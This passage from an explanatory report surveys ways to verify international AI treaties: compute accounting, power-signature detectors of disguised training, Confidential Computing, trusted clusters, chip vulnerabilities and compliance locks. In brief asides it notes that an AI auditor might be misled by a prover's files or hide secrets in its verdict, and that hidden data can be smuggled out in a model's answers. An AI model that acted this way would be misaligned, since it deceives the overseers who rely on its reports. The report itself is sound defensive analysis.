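| 60 percent | 13.9 million | 36 percent | 3,600 |

If the Verifier assumes 50 percent utilization but an honest operator reached only 40 percent, about 2,300 chips appear to have done secret work. If the Verifier assumes 40 percent but the operator reached 50 percent, about 2,300 chips were free for other work, and only about 360 look unexplained. Over 90 days, those 2,300 chips could do 30 percent as many operations as the declared run.

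Baker and co-authors would assume a high utilization, so that a Prover can't gain hidden compute by being more efficient than expected. The figure should still be achievable in practice by good engineers, to protect honest operators, and the Verifier could help operators reach it. They note that training runs commonly achieve around 50 percent utilization.

This uncertainty matters more for bigger clusters. The difference between assuming 40 and 50 percent utilization is about 19 percent of all the chip-hours. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would be 19,000 chips, far more than the thousands that count as large-scale. For the largest clusters, the Verifier therefore needs a much better estimate of utilization than a general industry figure. It could get one by modeling how fast the declared workload should run on the cluster's hardware. A 2026 paper by Tom Kimpson and colleagues also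 found that power measurements place a much tighter limit on hidden compute once the Verifier can re-run the declared work.

Baker and co-authors suggest two other ways to do the accounting. One is for the Verifier to estimate the number of operations directly from the power draw. This requires knowing how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy, which varies with the type of calculation, the clock speed and the temperature. Training programs often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results, so the chips do more operations than the declared work requires. The Verifier would have to limit this repetition, which would make training less efficient. The method suits inference better because inference normally involves no such repetition.

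The last option is to examine how the chips' power draw changes over time. If each declared workload has a recognizable signature, the Verifier can count the hours in which the power draw matched one.

Re-running confirms the operation count used in the accounting formula, and the accounting in turn limits how much spare compute a Prover could use to fake records. A Prover might still exaggerate how much compute a declared workload needed, so the Verifier would also have to look for duplicated or pointless calculations. Baker and co-authors consider pointless calculations especially hard to detect.

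### Telling training from other work

A treaty that only banned large training runs could be verified with a coarser test. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discuss how to show that known chips are not taking part in such a run. The Verifier would first exclude machines incapable of large-scale training, then classify the activity of the rest until the chip-hours left unclassified were too few for a violation. The Verifier could do much of this using measurements from outside the chips, without anyone seeing the Prover's code.

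The test can't tell an allowed training run from a forbidden one, or detect the deployment of an untested model. Baker and co-authors therefore treat classification as a supplement that can't complete any subgoal. Scher and Thiergart themselves thought a state could easily fool many versions of it, for example by accepting slower training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used the readings that chips produce about themselves and identified training with 98 percent accuracy across nine types of GPU. Detection fell to 43 percent against the most effective disguise. The readings also come from software that the operator controls, so a cheating operator could replace them with false ones.

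In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp, one of Baker's co-authors, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The Verifier could own this probe. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power draw changes briefly each time it updates the weights.

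They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, its average detection rate across the models was probably between 48 and 88 percent, rising to at least 98 percent with an extra rule that looked for weight updates. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even a disguise that works forces a secret project to use more chips or take longer, which gives the other checks a better chance of detecting it.

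A classifier of this kind depends on the Verifier roughly predicting how a cheat will behave. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording the power signature of approved work while inspectors review the code, and later flagging anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model. Although the detector learned only from declared inference and idle time, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

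It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. At the same rate, 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A Verifier could not investigate each one, so it would have to look for alarms that occurred on many chips at once.

The detector's accuracy also depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left a type of declared work out of them, the detector usually raised constant alarms whenever the chip did that work, which made the mistake obvious. When training got into the recordings, the detector could miss hidden training entirely. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector on known training that resembles what a cheat might hide. They would also have to record on several days, because with a short reference from one day, the detector flagged 29 percent of the same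 declared work on other days.

These power measurements all come from single chips, but a large cluster combines the signals of thousands. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines a whole data center, using a detector that follows the regular rhythm of training steps in the total power draw. The detector found training hidden within declared inference, but only in simulated data. None of the experiments tested a detector against a state that had studied it and adapted. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report still describes indirect methods as hard to make robust against determined cheating.

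Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in restricting the network than in interpreting power readings. Chips would work in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text prompts and answers are small enough to pass through a slow connection, but large training runs normally require groups to exchange far more data because each has to share its updates to the weights. Inspectors could confirm the limit by checking the cables and network equipment and installing cameras, without seeing any code or replacing any chips. The restriction would be less effective against training methods that need less communication, and it would also hamper permitted services that handle images or video.

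## Protecting secrets and securing the equipment

Most of these checks require access to the weights, code, training data and prompts that a Prover least wants a rival to see. Baker and co-authors note that avoiding serious leaks has historically been crucial to making verification politically acceptable. The analysis therefore has to happen on a machine where the Prover is confident that its secrets can't get out and the Verifier is confident that nobody has rigged the results.

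### Confidential Computing

Suppose the Verifier wants to test how dangerous a model is by asking it secret questions about biological weapons. With Confidential Computing, the two sides first agree on a program that will ask the questions and grade the answers, and both can read its code. When the chip starts, it measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement, a step called attestation, so each side can confirm remotely that the agreed program is running. The Prover then sends the model's weights and the Verifier sends the questions, both encrypted so that only this program on this hardware can decrypt them. The program runs the test and the chip signs the result, without the Prover seeing the questions or the Verifier seeing the weights.

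Confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips protects weights, prompts and generated text, both in memory and on the connections between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions of the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

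The result could still leak something, because a dishonest Verifier could write tests that copy out the weights. The two sides can prevent this by limiting the output to a few bits. A pass or fail is one bit, while a one-terabyte model has 8 trillion, so copying it through a thousand one-bit tests a day would take about 22 million years. Smaller secrets need more care, since a few kilobytes could contain an algorithm or some training data. The agreed program could also let tests run the model without reading individual weights. The Prover could ask to see the tests in advance, but that would make it easier to cheat on them.

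Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, can show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. They required far too much computing to be practical in early 2025, when Baker and co-authors estimated that one method needed about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model. The methods they reviewed also did not hide the model's architecture.

### Trusted clusters

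A trusted cluster protects secrets with guards and walls. The Verifier supplies and operates the chips and other equipment, and makes sure that nobody tampers with them. The Prover controls the space around them. It blocks unauthorized cables and radio signals, checks that operators don't carry out storage devices, and ensures that screens show only what they should. A large amount of data can enter the cluster, but only the agreed answer can leave. If the Prover knows which tests the Verifier is running, it can check the answer's content as well as its length. Someone might still bribe a guard, but the Prover already takes that risk in its own data centers.

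If the Verifier has to use the Prover's type of chip, a backdoor in it could compromise the results. One safeguard is to have the Prover convert its code to run on chips the Verifier trusts and compare the results. Another is to calculate how the Prover's chips should perform and look for differences. The Verifier could also imitate the chips in software, but an expert told Baker that this costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip, so it would work only for very small samples.

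*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) proposed a similar facility, a neutral data center that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard together. The Prover's own data centers would produce cryptographic commitments to their data, such as hashes, and the neutral site would later check the data against those commitments.

### Who does the testing

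Tests written completely in advance leak the least information, because their output can be a single bit. But they can miss violations that their writers did not foresee. Requiring the Prover to submit code and data in a standard format would reduce this problem.

Human auditors can follow up a strange result with a new test, but to do that they have to see intermediate results, which they may remember and pass on. The parties could limit how much information auditors receive or, at the extreme, physically isolate volunteer auditors.

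AI auditors could investigate as flexibly as people, and the parties could erase the AI's memory afterwards. In 2025, Baker and co-authors did not know when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents have become much more capable since then, but reliability is still a concern. The Verifier would have to be sure that nothing in the Prover's files could mislead the auditor, and the Prover would have to be sure that the auditor could not hide secrets in its verdict.

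Fixed tests are a sensible default, and the RAND team designed its methods to work with them alone. If a result is unclear, the parties could allow a longer output or let more people examine the declaration, starting with the Prover's own employees. They could also publish the general method so experts can look for weaknesses, while the Verifier keeps some of its tests secret.

### Storing users' prompts

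Re-running samples of a deployed model's work requires keeping the prompts, which may include medical records or classified intelligence. Even if the Verifier never reads them, storing them creates a risk of leaks and may conflict with data protection law. Some AI companies also let customers opt out of all data retention.

Baker and co-authors suggest several remedies, which states could combine. The company could delete prompts after a few days if checks find no discrepancy. It could encrypt them and store them in the customer's country, or large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request. Small customers could be exempt from detailed checks, but these customers might not notice if the company served them a somewhat smaller model than it declared, which would free some compute for secret work.

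The company could also keep only a small sample of its exchanges. It would send the Verifier a hash of each exchange, and the Verifier would choose hashes at random without seeing the text. The company would keep the chosen exchanges and delete the rest. It would have to commit to a whole batch before learning which exchanges the Verifier had chosen, because it might otherwise alter its records. As with training segments, a few hundred random checks could be enough, a tiny share of a popular service's traffic.

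Storage costs roughly 0.01 percent as much as running the model, so the main problem is privacy. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic recorder makes this problem harder because the Prover must keep all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. The Prover could delete the data early only if the Verifier made its checks quickly.

### Weaknesses in current chips

Many AI chips already have Confidential Computing, but under a treaty it would have to withstand attacks by a government that controls the chips. Baker and co-authors doubt that the current or next generation could.

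Such features have a mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Confidential Computing and related technologies from Intel and AMD. However, up-to-date iPhones have become much harder to break into since the mid-2010s.

Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to put speed first, since security can slow a chip down or delay its release. Security experts whom Baker interviewed often recommended giving security a separate region of the chip, which is simpler to protect, but leading AI chips lacked one. Hardware companies rarely invite top outside researchers to attack their products. The Verifier may not trust the chip's designer or factory, especially in an agreement between the United States and China. Engineers can fix some flaws with software updates, but they usually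 can't repair the hardware after manufacture.

Insecure chips might therefore need replacing. The RAND team estimated that this could cost $120 billion, based on 4 million chips (about Nvidia's data center shipments in 2023) at $30,000 each. Replacing the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's later count, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, would cost about $600 billion at the same price. The extra cost would be much lower if owners bought secure chips when their old ones wore out, but that would take years.

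Later research supports these doubts. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat the protections on recent Intel and AMD processors. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running work without any protection. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they expect customers to trust whoever houses the server. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update.

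In a treaty, the Prover houses the server, but the Verifier can't trust the Prover. A forged attestation could make a false certificate look genuine. The finding is less damaging for trusted clusters, where both sides control who has physical access to the machines.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips need not be perfectly tamper-proof if inspectors can tell afterwards that someone interfered with them, a standard it compares to IAEA verification. Baker and co-authors likewise require only that nobody can secretly disable secure boot, and would have inspectors check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Under this standard, security depends on inspections and cameras as well as on the chip.

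### Vetting taps and sensors

The Prover also has to trust the devices attached to its clusters, because a network tap with hidden functions could spy on a cluster or sabotage it.

To prevent this, all parties could use the same simple, public design, perhaps one they develop together. The Prover would oversee manufacture and assembly, scan the finished devices and take a random sample of them apart. It would also keep the devices off the internet, so they could not easily send data to the Verifier and the Verifier could not send a harmful command to many of them at once. The Verifier has to make sure the Prover does not alter the devices to hide a violation. It could buy parts from suppliers it trusts, use enclosures that show tampering, and regularly inspect a random sample while the Prover's staff watch.

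The chips inside the devices are harder to check. Laboratories can remove a chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the chip. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways to check chips from design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. Taps and sensors don't need the most advanced chips, and Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could make the chips for them together in older factories.

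Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. In their recorder, optical splitters, which have no processor or software, copy the light signals in the fibers so each side can check what the other side's processors send. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

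The recorder can't remove messages hidden in an AI model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send out 40 megabits of hidden data per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable could nearly close this channel.

### Compliance locks

A compliance lock prevents violations directly. In one version, called offline licensing, a chip limits its own performance unless it regularly receives a signed license. The Verifier issues the license after checking certificates of what the chip has run. If licenses lasted 30 days, chips in a hidden cluster would become nearly useless within about a month, even if inspectors never found them. A more ambitious lock would check each workload automatically. States could also put the lock in a tamper-proof enclosure around the server, so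 that it would work with chips that have no built-in lock.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by the researcher James Petrie to put 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each of which counts down an allowance of authorized computation. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of the space on an H100. The difficulty is making them secure enough that an owner can't bypass them.

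Whoever issues the licenses could also shut down a rival's AI industry in a dispute or a war. Shorter licenses give a dishonest state less time to cheat, but they also give an honest state less time to respond if the Verifier withholds a license. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for an international Executive Council to disable chips remotely if it can't verify compliance.

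Baker and co-authors discuss two ways to limit the Verifier's power to shut down chips. One is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. The other is to have the Prover issue licenses from a small set of its own chips while the Verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The Verifier would learn of every license but could not refuse one. To guard against sabotage, the Prover could keep backup licensing chips in highly secure places. This arrangement gives up automatic enforcement, but a hidden cluster would still be hard to run because it would need licenses that the Verifier can see.

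### What researchers still have to solve

The RAND team selected problems that are hard, neglected and important for verification, and left out technology that governments could easily abuse. The main technical ones are:

| Problem | What a solution would allow |
|---|---|
| Check a scanned chip against its claimed design | Trust in security features on a rival's chips |
| Work out from tap data what a cluster ran | Independent checks for undeclared work |
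| Detect code and data designed to fake a record | Reliable checks by re-running samples |
| Predict a workload's best utilization and power draw | Smaller margins of error in compute accounting |
| Build tamper-proof server enclosures | Locks for servers with insecure chips |

Most of these problems had received little or no attention by early 2025. People securing ordinary computer systems can usually rely on someone, such as the chip designer or the cloud company, but a treaty Verifier has to consider that the designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user may all be working together under government direction.

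Baker and co-authors would start with development and pilot programs, then have leading experts attack the resulting designs, and only then manufacture and install the equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology could run the attack tests as an international competition, or intelligence agencies could do them. This order avoids wasting the limited time of top security teams and manufacturers on immature designs.

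Funding was small compared with the task. The Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on devices that combine network taps with tamper-resistant enclosures. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy said it expected to grant $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms, not all of it for verification. At the upper end, the two sums total $14.1 million, enough to buy about 470 chips at $30,000 each.

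Researchers have made some progress since then. The power experiments by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp address part of the power modeling problem, but only on single chips. Cankaya and colleagues have designed their traffic recorder and now want security specialists to attack it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* page, the lab expects to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems later.

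New features inside AI chips will take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them, plus another 4 years for them to be used widely enough. It warns that hardware controls depend on chip production being concentrated in a few companies, and that this may not last much beyond that period.

### A more optimistic view

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. The agreements they consider verifiable today mostly involve sharing knowledge, sharing chips or pooling resources, much as states have done in other fields. They do not think states can yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort. Baker and co-authors address this same problem, which is the hardest part of verification, and the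 two reports agree more closely on it than in their headline conclusions. Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, so they are not fully independent.

Their assumptions differ most on scale. Baker and co-authors limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may sharply reduce the computing power needed, so checks would have to cover small sites too. Harack and colleagues also assume that treaties may have to govern secret military and intelligence uses, which makes protecting information even more important.

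Harack and colleagues think checks that rely on staff are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. Baker and co-authors think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could each cover all four subgoals, though they are uncertain how well these would work.

They are more hopeful about existing Confidential Computing, which they think states could quickly use to govern an important share of AI chips. The attack by Chuang and colleagues weakens the case for doing this soon, but the plan also calls for joint inspection and constant monitoring of the hardware, which would make physical attacks harder. The first research priority that Harack and colleagues list is to find out how well Confidential Computing withstands extremely sophisticated attacks.

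Both teams think separate devices would be easier to secure than new features inside AI chips. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. Baker and co-authors expect precise checks could require millions of devices, and they consider the analysis of tap data an unsolved problem. The teams' views differ partly because the devices in Harack and colleagues' plan only produce commitments to the network traffic, and the neutral data center later examines the original data. That makes the devices simpler, but the parties would still have to build and secure the neutral site, and nobody yet knows how much the whole system would cost or how long it would take to install at scale.
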